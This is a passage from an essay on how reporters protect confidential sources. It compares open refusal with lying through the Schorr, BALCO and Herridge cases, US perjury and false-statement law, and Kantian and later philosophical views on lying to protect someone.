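The House voted 269 to 115 to have its ethics committee investigate the leak, Time reported. CBS suspended Schorr, and the Justice Department looked into whether he had broken the espionage laws, according to Time's *Shutting Off the Sources*. The ethics committee hired former FBI agents, who interviewed members of Pike's committee and their staff but failed to find the source, so it subpoenaed Schorr.

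Schorr appeared on 15 September 1976 and openly refused to name his source. "To betray a source would for me be to betray myself," he said, in testimony quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Daniel Schorr*. He told the committee that if he gave up a confidential source, many other reporters would lose future sources, and the public would ultimately lose most. He risked jail for contempt of Congress. By his account, the committee voted six to five against citing him and denounced him instead.

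Schorr's refusal restored his reputation. Richard Salant of CBS News, who had made him sign an undated resignation letter, now asked him to come back. Schorr declined because he thought he had no future there. He did, however, tell The Harvard Crimson that trying to hide his own role was his most serious mistake, and in 2001 he called it "the one stupid thing" he regretted.

Schorr's lying and his refusal to answer only partly explain how his profession treated him. CBS had several other reasons to be angry with him. Its affiliated stations were worried about legislation on cable television and did not want a quarrel with Congress, and he had taken the report to another publisher. A *New York Times* editorial headed "Selling Secrets" attacked him for asking the *Voice* to pay the Reporters Committee for the report, which had nothing to do with his denial. A public television camera in the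 hearing room also gave his refusal an audience, and he thought the camera made a big difference.

The two methods differed much more clearly in how well they protected the source. The denial lasted about two days and was doubtful from the start. The refusal still protected the source 25 years later, when Schorr told C-SPAN that he had never named the source to anyone and did not think he would even if the source had died.

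### BALCO: a source who blamed the government

The Bay Area Laboratory Co-operative (BALCO) was a Californian company at the centre of a federal prosecution over steroids in sport. Prosecutors charged four people in February 2004 and gave the defence transcripts of athletes' secret testimony to a grand jury. Troy Ellerman, the lawyer for BALCO's vice president, James Valente, signed a court order that forbade him to disclose this testimony to the press.

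The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Defense Attorney in BALCO Case Pleads Guilty to Charges Related to Leak* (2007) describes what he did next. In June 2004 he let Mark Fainaru-Wada of the *Chronicle* come to his office and copy out the testimony of the sprinter Tim Montgomery. After the newspaper published it, Ellerman told the judge, Susan Illston, that he was "angry" about the leak. He then swore in a written declaration that he "had no idea" who was responsible. In October he asked her to dismiss the charges against Valente, claiming that "repeated government leaks" had made a fair trial practically impossible. In November, while she was still considering the request, he let Fainaru-Wada copy the testimony of the baseball players Barry Bonds, Jason Giambi and Gary Sheffield.

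The *Chronicle* began publishing the players' testimony in December, and Illston referred the leaks to the Justice Department. In May 2006 prosecutors subpoenaed Fainaru-Wada and his colleague Lance Williams, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Notable events in the BALCO investigation* (2007). Both refused to name a source. Another judge, Jeffrey White, held them in contempt and ordered them to prison, but let them stay free while they appealed.

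Other people eventually exposed Ellerman. A witness approached the FBI in the autumn of 2006. According to the SF Press Club, Josh Peter of Yahoo named Ellerman as the leaker that December, using information from Larry McCormick, a private investigator involved in the case. Ellerman pleaded guilty in February 2007 to two counts of contempt of court, one of obstructing justice and one of filing a false declaration. Prosecutors withdrew the subpoenas, and White cleared the reporters and their newspaper of contempt.

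The plea agreement called for at most two years in prison, but White sentenced Ellerman to two and a half. It was by far the harshest penalty from the steroids investigation, according to The New York Sun's *BALCO Leaker Gets 2½ Years in Prison*. White also ordered him to give speeches at law schools about the importance of honesty, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *BALCO leaker sentenced to prison* (2007). Fainaru-Wada and Williams still would not confirm that he was their source.

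How much they knew about his lies is a little uncertain. That February, the American documentary series *Frontline* cautioned in its *Update on the BALCO Case* that nobody outside the *Chronicle* knew what the reporters and editors had known, or when. But Fainaru-Wada knew who had shown him Montgomery's testimony, and the press had covered Ellerman's motion. Unless he missed the coverage, he knew that Ellerman was falsely blaming the government for at least that leak. He may not have known about the sworn declaration.

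### Complicity or a promise kept

Ellerman's confession embarrassed people who had treated the two reporters as heroes of press freedom. *Los Angeles Times* columnist Tim Rutten thought the reporters had forfeited any right to journalistic privilege. Shafer (2007), in *The BALCO Mess*, quotes his charge that they were "conspiring with somebody you know is actively perverting the administration of justice". There was some dissent at the *Chronicle* too. According to the SF Press Club, veteran reporter Tom Abate asked during a newsroom celebration whether Ellerman had used his colleagues.

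Williams replied that reporters have few ways to persuade people to talk. They can offer confidentiality, he said, and "once you have done that, you have to keep your word." In a statement to Frontline he also argued, as Schorr had, that the public would lose if reporters could not keep their promises.

Peter Scheer, the executive director of the California First Amendment Coalition, went further and said he would not have done anything differently. In *The BALCO reporters had a slimy source, we now know*, he said the hard decision was whether to publish illegally leaked testimony at all. Once the *Chronicle* had decided to publish it, he saw no particular reason to draw a line at Ellerman's later deceptions, which he said were "incremental" and "did not differ in kind" from the original leak. He compared reporters to police officers, who rely on informants with bad motives and need only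 work out whether the information is accurate.

This seems wrong about the later deceptions. Ellerman broke a secrecy rule to give the public true information when he showed Fainaru-Wada the transcripts, but in the motion he gave a judge false information, accused other people of his own offence, and asked her to free his client on those grounds. The comparison with the police doesn't help much either, because an officer who knew his informant was lying to a judge in a current case would normally have to tell somebody.

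Scheer could still be right that the reporters should not have exposed Ellerman. Their promise did not depend on whether he was a decent person. Even the European codes that release a journalist from her promise when a source has lied to her would probably not have applied, because the transcripts were genuine and, as far as anyone knows, Ellerman had lied only to the court, not to the *Chronicle*.

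Shafer took a position between the two. He thought the loose rules that govern leaks gave Ellerman every "right" to deny being the source without the newspaper contradicting him. Some people would say Ellerman could even blame others. But Shafer felt "a little woozy" at the idea that the agreement also allowed Ellerman to break more laws while the *Chronicle* ignored it.

### Did the silence deceive anyone?

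Whether silence deceives someone depends largely on whether they have reason to expect a correction. Charles Bakaly's silence was informative because he had offered to correct any mistakes Don Van Natta made. Suppose Dunn tells Marsh he has decided that Crane leaked the lead tests, and that he assumes she would tell him if he were wrong. If she has always corrected him before and now says nothing, hoping he will keep believing it, she has deceived him about as effectively as if she had named Crane herself.

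Illston had no such reason to rely on the *Chronicle*. Newspapers don't normally check lawyers' motions for judges, and the reporters refused all questions about confidential sources, so she could infer nothing from their silence. Ellerman deceived her, and the reporters let him. Letting him do so can still be wrong, but it is a failure to prevent harm, and people usually judge such failures by what someone would have had to sacrifice to prevent the harm.

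The *Chronicle* could have cleared the prosecutors without naming Ellerman by reporting that Montgomery's testimony had not come from the government. But that would have narrowed the search to the defence side, where people would have looked first at Ellerman, the lawyer who was trying to profit from the leak. He would have called it a breach of the promise, and he would probably have been right.

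The newspaper's readers had more reason than the judge to expect a correction. People assume that a newspaper will give some sign when it repeats an accusation it knows to be false. If a paper in the *Chronicle*'s position reports without comment that a defence lawyer has blamed the government for a leak, the report is literally true but misleading. The paper could avoid this by not covering the motion, though readers might notice the omission. Shafer also complained that during the long fight over the subpoenas the *Chronicle* gave no hint that its relationship with the source was morally doubtful. It could have admitted, without pointing to Ellerman, that sources sometimes behave badly and that it would protect them anyway.

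The people Ellerman blamed were better able to defend themselves than Stahl was, because they had lawyers and investigators. Ellerman's motion failed, and Valente eventually pleaded guilty. But the Society of Professional Journalists' *A Self-Serving Leak*, a case study by Fred Brown, notes that for a time people thought the U.S. attorney's office in San Francisco was the source. In the autumn of 2004, the reporters could not have known whether Illston would grant the motion. If she had been about to dismiss the case because of a lie they could disprove, their silence would have been much harder to defend.

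Reporters can prepare for this when they promise confidentiality. According to Brown's case study, some journalists favour warning sources that they may need to reconsider or renegotiate the promise, for instance if the source lied to or manipulated them. If a source knows before he talks that the promise won't cover false accusations against other people, he can't complain when the reporter corrects one. Some sources would refuse to talk on those terms, and Ellerman might well have been one of them.

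### Going back for more

The promise can justify the reporters' silence, but not Fainaru-Wada's second visit to Ellerman's office. He owed Ellerman secrecy about what had already happened, and by November he could have kept his word completely without going back.

The visit also helped Ellerman in a way that silence did not, because he was arguing that leaks had made a fair trial impossible, and every new story based on secret testimony gave him another leak to complain about. Shafer thought that by going back, Fainaru-Wada almost seemed "to be sanctioning" the motion to dismiss. In *BALCO Sleazoids*, Byrne (2007) also argued that the breach of ethics was continuing to use the transcripts after Ellerman had asked for the dismissal.

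The second visit produced most of what made the reporting valuable, which makes these critics' position harder to defend. Phil Bronstein, the *Chronicle*'s editor, said the reporting had started a national debate about steroids and ultimately led to stricter rules in Major League Baseball (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005). The first visit had produced the testimony of Montgomery, a sprinter. The testimony of the baseball players Bonds, Giambi and Sheffield came from the second visit, in November, and it's hard to imagine baseball reacting in the same way without it. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel, whom Shafer quotes, held that the duty of the press is to publish, not "to be concerned with the morals of its sources."

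Bickel's principle is a good reason to accept documents from an unpleasant person, but a weaker one when that person is using the resulting stories to mislead a court, particularly when the reporter could have waited. The players' testimony would have been just as newsworthy after Illston had ruled on the motion. Fainaru-Wada could also have told Ellerman that he would not come back until the motion was withdrawn. That would have kept the promise and might have ended the false accusation, though Ellerman could have taken the transcripts to another newspaper. Nobody outside the *Chronicle* knows whether Fainaru-Wada tried this, because neither reporter would discuss Ellerman even after Ellerman had confessed.

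## Catherine Herridge: refusing to answer under oath

Mark Fainaru-Wada and Lance Williams avoided prison because other people exposed their source, Troy Ellerman, first. Nobody has exposed the source whom Catherine Herridge, a former Fox News reporter, refused under oath to name in 2023. A federal judge later ordered her to pay $800 a day until she does, and she has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear her case.

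### The search for a leaker

Yanping Chen moved from China to the United States in 1987 and later became an American citizen. In 1998 she founded the University of Management and Technology in Virginia. Many of its students were in the armed forces, and the Defense Department helped pay their fees. The FBI began investigating Chen in 2010 over statements on her immigration forms about her work in China in the 1980s. Agents searched her home and the university's main office, but in 2016 prosecutors decided not to charge her.

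In 2017 Fox News reported that Chen had concealed earlier work for the Chinese military. Herridge wrote the printed versions of the stories, which also suggested that the university might be helping the Chinese government collect information about American troops. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Chen v. FBI* (2025) that Fox published photographs the FBI had seized from Chen's home, an FBI record of an interview with her daughter, and details from her immigration papers. The Defense Department stopped supporting the university's students in 2018, and enrolment fell sharply.

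Chen sued the FBI and other federal agencies, not Herridge, under the Privacy Act, which generally forbids agencies to disclose their records about a person without her consent. To win damages, she has to show that somebody leaked the records deliberately, which is hard to do without knowing who leaked them. Her lawyers questioned 18 current and former government employees and obtained written declarations from 22 people connected with the investigation, but could not identify the leaker. In 2022 they subpoenaed Herridge.

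People disagree about whether this source deserves protection. The law professor Jonathan Turley (2026), in *Last Stand at the High Court*, argues that Herridge exposed a possible threat to national security and that much of what she reported was already public. Chen's lawyer, Andrew Phillips, sees the source as a government official who used confidential files to smear someone. He said such an official should not escape because he or she "happens to launder his or her wrongdoing via a journalist" (Richer and Tucker, *Fox News reporter held in contempt for refusing to reveal source*, 2024). Chen says the publicity brought her hate mail and death threats.

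The federal appeals court in Washington allows a litigant to override reporter's privilege in a civil case if the information is crucial to her claim and she has exhausted every reasonable alternative. Judge Christopher Cooper found that Chen met both conditions. In August 2023 he ordered Herridge to answer questions about who gave her the material and why.

### What she told Chen's lawyer

Herridge testified under oath on 26 September 2023. She declined dozens of times to answer questions about her sources, but she answered some questions, as Cooper described in *Chen v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024). She agreed that his order required her to identify whoever had given her the Privacy Act material, and she admitted several times that she knew who it was.

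Herridge would not name her source or say when or in what form she had received the material. She also declined to discuss how Fox prepared the stories, why it published them when it did, and why it included some material and omitted other material.

Answering even the questions about date and form could have narrowed the search a lot. Chen believed the material came from a PowerPoint presentation that the lead FBI agent on her case had created. Her suspects included that agent, a few other government agents, and Stephen Rhoads, an FBI informant who had also been an on-the-record source for Herridge's stories.

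Herridge could have helped Chen narrow down who the source was without discussing any names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chen had 22 equally likely suspects, so each had about a 5% chance of being the source. If Herridge had confirmed that she received the PowerPoint, and only six of the suspects had ever had a copy, the chance for each of those six would have risen to about 17%. If she had then said when she received it, and only two of the six had a copy by that date, the chance for each of the two would have risen to 50%.

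Cooper's opinion does not record whether Chen's lawyer also asked Herridge about each suspect by name. If he did, refusing to answer every time would have protected the source but left any innocent agents under suspicion.

Herridge's most revealing answer was that she knew who the source was. The easiest lie would have been to say she didn't. She could have sworn that the photographs arrived in an unmarked envelope, and probably only the source could have contradicted her. Chen would then have had little left to ask. By admitting that she knew, Herridge made the contempt case against her very simple.

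### A refusal that judges could review

Herridge told Chen's lawyer that she had "no desire to defy a court order" but understood that she had to disobey this one to get it reviewed. She had already tried to appeal the order, and the appeals court had told her to refuse first and then appeal any finding of contempt. Someone who is not a party to a lawsuit can appeal a contempt finding immediately, and the appeals court will then also review the disobeyed order.

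On 29 February 2024 Cooper held Herridge in civil contempt. She had asked for a token fine of perhaps $1 a day, but he set it at $800 a day, writing that court orders "are not tollbooths that can be bypassed with spare change." He suspended the fine while she appealed. He limited the contempt to her refusal to answer questions about the source, because reporter's privilege at least arguably covered the questions about how Fox prepared its stories. He did not make Herridge pay Chen's costs, partly because Chen had argued that refusing was the normal route to an appeal.

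Herridge warned that naming the source would deter other people from talking to reporters. Cooper thought the evidence for this was weak. He cited a survey by the legal scholar RonNell Andersen Jones in which 62.5% of newsroom leaders said in 2007 that sources were as willing to speak confidentially as they had been five years before, and 25.5% said they were somewhat less willing. These are editors' impressions from almost twenty years ago, and editors rarely learn about people who decided not to come forward. But the survey weakens the claim that every court order of this kind does serious damage.

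On appeal, Herridge did not dispute that Chen needed the name and had looked everywhere else for it. She argued that Chen's claim was frivolous, and that judges should weigh the public's interest in national security reporting against a claim that might be worth as little as $1,000. On 30 September 2025, three judges unanimously rejected both arguments. Katsas wrote that at least some of the material, such as the seized photographs, plausibly came from a violation of the Privacy Act, and that an earlier decision by the court did not allow the broader weighing she wanted. In May 2026, the full court declined to rehear the case, and none of its judges asked for a vote.

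She then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to delay enforcement. Chief Justice John Roberts granted a temporary delay on 26 June, but the Court refused a longer one on 2 July, according to its docket for *Herridge v. Chen* (2026). Only Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that he would have granted it.

Herridge started paying that month. Turley says she posted an $800 cheque every day, using money from her two children's college funds. Chen asked Cooper to raise the fine, to $5,000 a day according to Turley, and to forbid anyone to help Herridge pay it. Instead, Cooper suspended the fine again on 7 August. He also ordered that her money be returned, The Desk (2026) reported. She had paid $14,400, or 18 days of fines, according to *The Supreme Court Has a Chance to Defend Confidential Sources* (Stern, 2026).

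Herridge petitioned the Supreme Court for a full review in October 2026. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press filed a brief supporting her on 6 November, according to its *Chen v. FBI* (2024), which tracks the case. On 2 December City Journal's *Catherine Herridge and What’s at Stake for Investigative Journalism* reported that the justices were expected to decide that week whether to take the case. If they decline, the fines will resume, and Stern, of the advocacy group Freedom of the Press Foundation, warns that Cooper could eventually send her to jail. If they accept, the fines will stay suspended until the Court has finished with the case.

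The Court has considered only once, in *Branzburg*, whether the First Amendment protects reporters from having to give evidence about their sources, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Reporter’s Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026). That is a good reason to take the case. But Chen's lawyers, Ramkumar, Phillips and Thomson (2026), point out in *Opposition to Application for a Stay of the Mandate* that Cooper twice considered the broader test Herridge wants and concluded that she would probably lose under it too. Outsiders can't fully judge that conclusion, because documents about the FBI investigation are still secret and may have influenced Cooper. In August, the Freedom of the Press Foundation announced in *Release sealed documents in Herridge reporter’s privilege case* that it had asked the court to release them.

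News organisations have mostly supported Herridge, and twenty-five of them joined a brief for her in 2024. CBS, which had recently laid her off, said the contempt finding should concern all Americans who value a free press. The network had earlier been unwilling to keep Joe Klein after he lied on air about a novel.

### Contempt, perjury and false statements

Disobeying a court's order to answer is contempt, whereas lying under oath is perjury if the lie is material, meaning that it could influence the proceeding. A judge uses civil contempt to make a witness answer, so the penalty stops when she does. Perjury is a crime as soon as the witness lies, and the maximum sentence in federal court is normally five years.

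In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court explained why it treats refusing to answer differently from lying. Hugh Bryson, the president of a union of ships' cooks and stewards, had sworn in 1951 that he was not affiliated with the Communist Party. If he had refused to sign the statement, his union would have lost access to the federal labour board. A court convicted him of lying. Years later, after the justices had struck down a similar law, Bryson argued that the government had never had the right to ask. The justices ruled that he could be punished for lying even if it had not. A citizen may "decline to answer the question, or answer it honestly," Justice John Harlan wrote, but may not lie with impunity.

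Reporters often think that a judge has no right to ask about their sources. Under *Bryson*, a reporter is still not allowed to lie, even if she is right about that. She has to refuse openly and let a higher court decide whether the question was lawful, as Herridge did.

A reporter can also commit a crime by lying when she is not under oath. Section 1001 of title 18 of the United States Code prohibits knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents visited James Brogan, a union officer, at home and asked whether he had received cash or gifts from a company whose workers his union represented. He said no, but the agents already had records showing that he had taken money.

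The Supreme Court rejected an exception that some lower courts had made for people who simply denied their guilt. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, does not confer "a privilege to lie." Brogan's lie was a crime even though the agents already knew the truth. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but worried that investigators could use the statute to manufacture crimes by asking people questions they were likely to answer falsely.

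Reporters should probably worry about section 1001 more than perjury, because an agent can question them by phone, without an oath. If an FBI agent investigating the water department asked Marsh, "Was it Pell?", she could lawfully say that she doesn't discuss her sources, but answering "no" might be a felony. The same answer to Dunn would normally be legal. Bob Woodward, for example, lied to his friend Richard Cohen, not to an investigator.

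American courts are more lenient about true statements that mislead. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified at a bankruptcy hearing for his company. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had, and Bronston replied that the company had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it suggested that he had never had a personal account, when he had kept one in Geneva for several years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction. It held that a lawyer who gets an unresponsive answer should notice and ask again. Charles Bakaly benefited from the same principle when Judge Johnson acquitted him.

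Herridge might have tried a similar answer. If Chen's lawyer had asked who gave her the photographs, she could have replied, "Stephen Rhoads was a source for my stories," which was true and public. If the photographs came from someone else, that answer would have pointed Chen towards the wrong man without being perjury. But a competent lawyer would have repeated the question, and Herridge would have had to refuse or lie. *Bronston* would not have protected her from contempt either, because Cooper had ordered her to identify the source, and an evasive answer would not have complied with that order.

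| Who asks the reporter | She refuses | She misleads with a true statement | She gives a false answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A private person, such as Dunn | Legal | Normally legal | Normally legal |
| A federal agent, without a subpoena or oath | Legal | Usually legal, but risky | A crime under section 1001 if the answer is material |
| A lawyer, under oath and with a court order to answer | Contempt | Not perjury, but possibly contempt | Perjury if the answer is material |

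The main reason for treating a lie more severely is that nobody can review it until somebody discovers it. Because Herridge refused openly, Chen knew what she was missing and could ask Judge Cooper to compel an answer. He could set a fine, limit it to the right questions and suspend it, and appeal judges could consider whether he had gone too far. If Herridge had sworn that she didn't know the source, none of them would have known there was anything to decide. Chen might have given up a valid claim, or spent another year pursuing an innocent agent.

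### Has a reporter ever committed perjury for a source?

There seems to be no documented case of an American reporter lying under oath, or to federal investigators, to protect a source. The people in these cases who made false or misleading sworn statements were sources. Ellerman pleaded guilty to filing a false declaration, Bakaly signed one that Johnson called misleading, and Mark Felt may have lied to a grand jury. This makes sense, because people expect reporters to refuse to answer, while a suspected leaker who refuses usually looks guilty.

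The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no reporter has ever lied under oath about a source. If the lie succeeds, Chen, or whoever is asking, has no reason to keep looking. To prove that a reporter lied, prosecutors would usually have to find the source first, and by then they might have little interest in the reporter. The source would also have good reasons to keep quiet.

Suppose each such lie had a 10% chance of becoming public. If five reporters had lied, there would be a 59% chance that none of the lies had become public. If twenty had, the chance would fall to about 12%. So perjury by reporters is probably not common, but a handful of cases could easily have gone unnoticed. Few reporters have had the opportunity to lie under oath, because court orders to name a source are rare, as Cooper noted, and most disputes end before anyone has to testify.

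Some journalists, including Jonathan Aitken and Woodward, have been willing to lie to protect a source. But Woodward also said he would go to jail for one. Many reporters may be unwilling to lie to a court, partly because it is a crime and partly because refusing to answer there earns them respect.

### The price of honesty

These rules can leave an honest reporter worse off than a liar. If Herridge had sworn that the photographs came in an unmarked envelope and nobody found out, she would have paid no fines. Because she truthfully said she knew the source, she could owe $292,000 for each year the fines are in force. The fines would exceed the minimum damages Chen could win, $1,000, on the second day.

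A reporter who cared only about avoiding punishment might reasonably choose to lie. If a lie under oath had a 1 in 20 chance of leading to the maximum sentence of five years, the reporter's expected time in prison would be three months. Judith Miller, who wrote the *City Journal* article about Herridge, spent 85 days in jail in 2005, almost as long as those three months, for refusing to name a source to a grand jury when she worked for *The New York Times*. A perjurer would also often receive less than the maximum, which would make the expected time for lying shorter.

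The penalty for refusing is often lighter in practice than it sounds. More than two and a half years after Cooper held Herridge in contempt, she had paid fines for 18 days and was due to get all the money back. Ramkumar and colleagues had argued that she didn't need the Supreme Court's protection from the fines because she could recover them if she won. This is a fair legal point, but a journalist in her position would still have to find $800 every day in the meantime.

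Fox has paid Herridge's legal fees, although she left the network in 2019, and other reporters may not have such help. Toni Locy, a former *USA Today* reporter, was in a harder position in 2008, when she refused to name her sources for stories about Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom the FBI had investigated over the 2001 anthrax attacks. Columbia Journalism Review's *Private matters* reports that a judge fined her $500 a day for the first week, $1,000 a day for the second and $5,000 a day for the third, a total of $45,500, and forbade anyone to help her pay.

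Locy did not have to pay that either. An appeals court suspended the fines, and the contempt order lapsed after the Justice Department settled with Hatfill for $5.8 million later in 2008. The settlement suggests another advantage of refusing, which is that Locy could avoid naming anyone without destroying Hatfill's claim. She might have destroyed it if she had falsely sworn that no official had spoken to her.

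A reporter who refuses to answer can also decide to testify later. Miller left jail and testified after her source released her from her promise of confidentiality. A reporter who has lied under oath can't safely accept such a release, because a truthful answer would reveal her earlier answer as perjury. She depends on her source to keep quiet for as long as prosecutors could charge her.

These advantages don't fully answer the objection. A reporter without a wealthy former employer could lose her savings by refusing to answer, while one who lies well could lose nothing. But that comparison covers only the harm to the reporter. A successful lie would also harm Chen, who would never learn that the witness could have identified the leaker, and any agent she wrongly blamed as a result. Courts therefore have good reason to punish perjury more harshly than refusal, even if they rarely catch it.

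Lawmakers could also narrow the gap by reducing the penalties for refusal. Almost every state has a shield law, and under a strong one Herridge could, without penalty, have admitted that she knew the source and refused to name anyone. Cooper noted that Congress could pass a federal shield law "with a few strokes of a pen," but recent attempts have failed.

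## The pursuer at the door: what philosophers say about lying to someone who should not be told

Catherine Herridge could refuse to name her source and risk a fine, and higher courts could correct the judge if he was wrong. Philosophers have long argued about a much worse questioner, a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. A reporter would face the same problem if somebody meant to kill her source.

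### Constant, Kant and the murderer

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant argued that society would be impossible if everyone had an unconditional duty to tell the truth. He complained that a "German philosopher" had gone so far as to call it a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether our friend, whom he was pursuing, was hiding in our house.

Constant thought that every duty corresponds to somebody else's right, so we owe the truth only to a person who has a right to it. Since "no man has a right to a truth that injures others," he concluded that we may lie to the murderer.

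Immanuel Kant replied the same year in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, defending the view that Constant had attributed to him. According to *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025), Kant had never before argued in print for such an absolute duty. Neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door, and Kant didn't invent the example. Augustine had discussed a version of it, and by 1797 it was a stock exercise in university debates.

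Most people's first thought is that the householder should say nothing. Kant doesn't forbid this, but he considers only a man who "cannot avoid answering Yes or No." Timmermann explains that in the traditional story the pursuer holds a weapon and threatens to kill the householder too unless he answers.

Kant conceded that a lie would not wrong the murderer, who is forcing the householder to speak, but he thought it would wrong humanity in general. In his view, anyone who lies does what he can to make people stop believing one another's declarations, on which all contracts depend. He also thought Constant's "right to the truth" was confused, because truth isn't a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another.

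Kant then considered who would be to blame if the friend died. Suppose the householder says that his friend has gone, and the friend has in fact slipped out without his knowing. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant held the householder responsible for this death because he had lied. If he had told the truth as he knew it, neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house. And if the truth had led the murderer straight to the friend, Kant would have called the death an accident and not blamed the householder.

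Few philosophers accept this. Timmermann calls the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750. It is hard to see how lying to an armed man would make anyone trust contracts less. The argument about blame is lopsided too, since a householder can foresee the result of a truthful answer much more easily than an unlucky meeting in the street.

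But Constant's rule is much too loose. Marsh, the invented reporter, could use it to justify lying to Dunn, the head of the water department, because the truth would injure her source, Pell. She could also use it to justify lying to her readers about the lead in the water, because that truth would injure Dunn. Constant would presumably have said that the public has a right to know about its water, but then he would need some other way to decide who has a right to which truths. Joe Klein could easily have persuaded himself that nobody had a right to know who wrote *Primary Colors*.

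### When silence counts as a yes

Suppose Marsh later writes about a gang that smuggles guns through a port. Her source is Hobbs, one of the gang's drivers. Rudd, who runs the gang and has killed an informer before, stops her in a car park and asks, "Was it Hobbs?" He says he will take anything except "no" as a yes. Marsh is sure that Rudd would then kill Hobbs within the hour, and she has no way to warn Hobbs.

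This is the strongest case for a false denial, because Rudd doesn't need to be sure before acting. A uniform refusal may be enough against an employer or a columnist who wants to be fairly sure first.

A refusal would do little to protect Hobbs. Suppose Rudd thinks there is a 50% chance that Hobbs talked, and will kill Hobbs if he thinks the chance is above 25%. Even if Rudd went back on his threat and treated Marsh's refusal as no evidence at all, his estimate would stay at 50%, and he would kill Hobbs.

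A denial might save Hobbs. Suppose Rudd expects Marsh to say no whenever he names someone who isn't her source. If he thinks she would lie about a real source one time in five, her "no" lowers the chance that Hobbs is the source to about 17%, which is low enough to save him. If he thinks she would lie half the time, the chance falls only to 33%, and Hobbs still dies. Her lie saves him only if Rudd thinks she would lie to protect a source less than a third of the time.

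Kant would still forbid Marsh to lie. She has less reason to lie than the householder in his example, who had to answer yes or no, because she can avoid answering. On his view she should keep quiet, and if Rudd kills Hobbs, the guilt is Rudd's. This is consistent, but it means Hobbs could die because Marsh wouldn't tell a murderer one lie. I doubt many reporters would accept a source's trust on those terms.

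Kant's story about the unlucky meeting in the street is more useful to Marsh than his conclusion. If only Hobbs and one other driver, Lacey, knew the smuggling route, and Rudd believes that Hobbs wasn't her source, he will kill Lacey. Marsh can foresee this, so she would bear some of the blame even on a more ordinary view of responsibility than Kant's. To save both men, she would need a better lie, perhaps that a customs officer who has since left the country gave her the documents.

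Timmermann quotes a cleverer suggestion from Michaelis for dealing with a murderer: "Tell the truth. He will think it a lie!" That might work if the pursuer were certain that Marsh would try to deceive him, but if she misjudged him, she would have given him Hobbs's name.

### A right to a secret and a right to lie for it

The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote separate books about lying and secrecy because she thought they needed different treatment. She presumed that a lie was wrong unless the liar could justify it, but she made no such presumption about keeping a secret: "Whereas every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not" (quoted in Richard Lee's *Bok*, 2011).

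Marsh therefore needs no special excuse for refusing to discuss Pell with Dunn. Her promise also gives her a reason to refuse. Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* (2011) summarizes Bok as holding that a person who pledges silence gives up some freedom of action, and that a professional's pledge has extra weight because confidentiality is useful to society. These are reasons to keep the secret, but whether Marsh may lie to keep it is a separate question.

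Bok's *Lying* (1978) proposes a three-step test. Someone considering a lie should first look for a truthful alternative, then weigh the moral reasons for and against the lie, and finally ask whether a public of reasonable people would accept lies of this kind. That public must include people who might be lied to, because liars tend to overrate their own reasons and overlook the harm to others.

A lie to Dunn fails at the first step because Marsh can refuse to answer. Bob Woodward's lie to Richard Cohen about Mark Felt is harder to judge. It spared Felt a serious risk, but Woodward's editor could have stopped the column. The lie to Rudd passes quite easily, because Marsh has no truthful way to save Hobbs and hardly anyone would object to a rule that let people lie to a killer about his next victim. Bok rejects Kant's absolute prohibition on lying for much the same reason.

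She would be far more suspicious of a general licence for reporters. In *Can Lawyers Be Trusted?* (1990), an essay about lawyers who keep their clients' crimes secret, she argued that every society needs limits on violence, deceit and betrayal (going back on one's word). In her view, any profession that wants an exemption has a heavy burden of proof and must consider the damage to trust as well as the harm to individuals. She compared the damage to trust to air pollution, which builds up from countless separate acts.

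Bok was also wary of professional secrecy that shields continuing wrongdoing. Her examples included lawyers who could not disclose a planned fraud. Her concern counts more against the BALCO reporters' silence about Troy Ellerman, who was deceiving a judge while they protected him, than against a lie to Rudd.

The test has a practical weakness. Marsh must apply it alone in a car park, within seconds, by imagining a public, and she may well imagine one that agrees with her. The test is much more reliable for newsrooms that write their rules in advance.

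A deeper problem is that some lies stop working once the public has approved them. Bok's own case against lying relies on a similar point. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, explains that a liar could not announce her private policy of lying and still benefit from it. In the Kantian version, which Pruss (2001) sets out in *Lying, Deception and Kant*, no murderer would believe what he heard if everybody lied to murderers.

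Suppose the journalists' associations amended their codes to say that a reporter must deny that someone is a source whenever a life is at stake. Most people would approve, but Rudd could read the code too. He would expect Marsh to deny that Hobbs was her source whether or not it was true, so after her denial he would still think there was a 50% chance that Hobbs was.

This means the lie is most effective when people rarely tell it and the profession hasn't publicly promised to tell it. That doesn't show the lie is wrong, and even under such a code, a "no" would be better than a silence that Rudd takes as a yes. Bok can reply that Marsh only has to be able to defend this kind of lie in public, not advertise it. That is a fair reply for one reporter, but it works less well for a professional body, which would have to leave its real rule unwritten.

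### Questions that nobody could rightly answer

In *Speech Matters*, Seana Shiffrin, who teaches law and philosophy at the University of California, Los Angeles, tries to keep most of Kant's strictness while allowing the lie that nearly everybody would tell. She starts from the fact that people can't see into one another's minds. Speech is the only precise way to tell others what we think, and we need it to cooperate, understand our duties and settle conflicts without violence. Someone who lies acts on a motive that would make it irrational to rely on speech if everyone acted on it.

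So Shiffrin thinks a lie is wrong even if nobody believes it. The philosopher Jennifer Saul gives an example of such a lie in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*. A frightened witness swears that he did not see a murder, although everyone in court knows from security footage that he did. He can't hope to deceive anyone, but most people would still say he lied.

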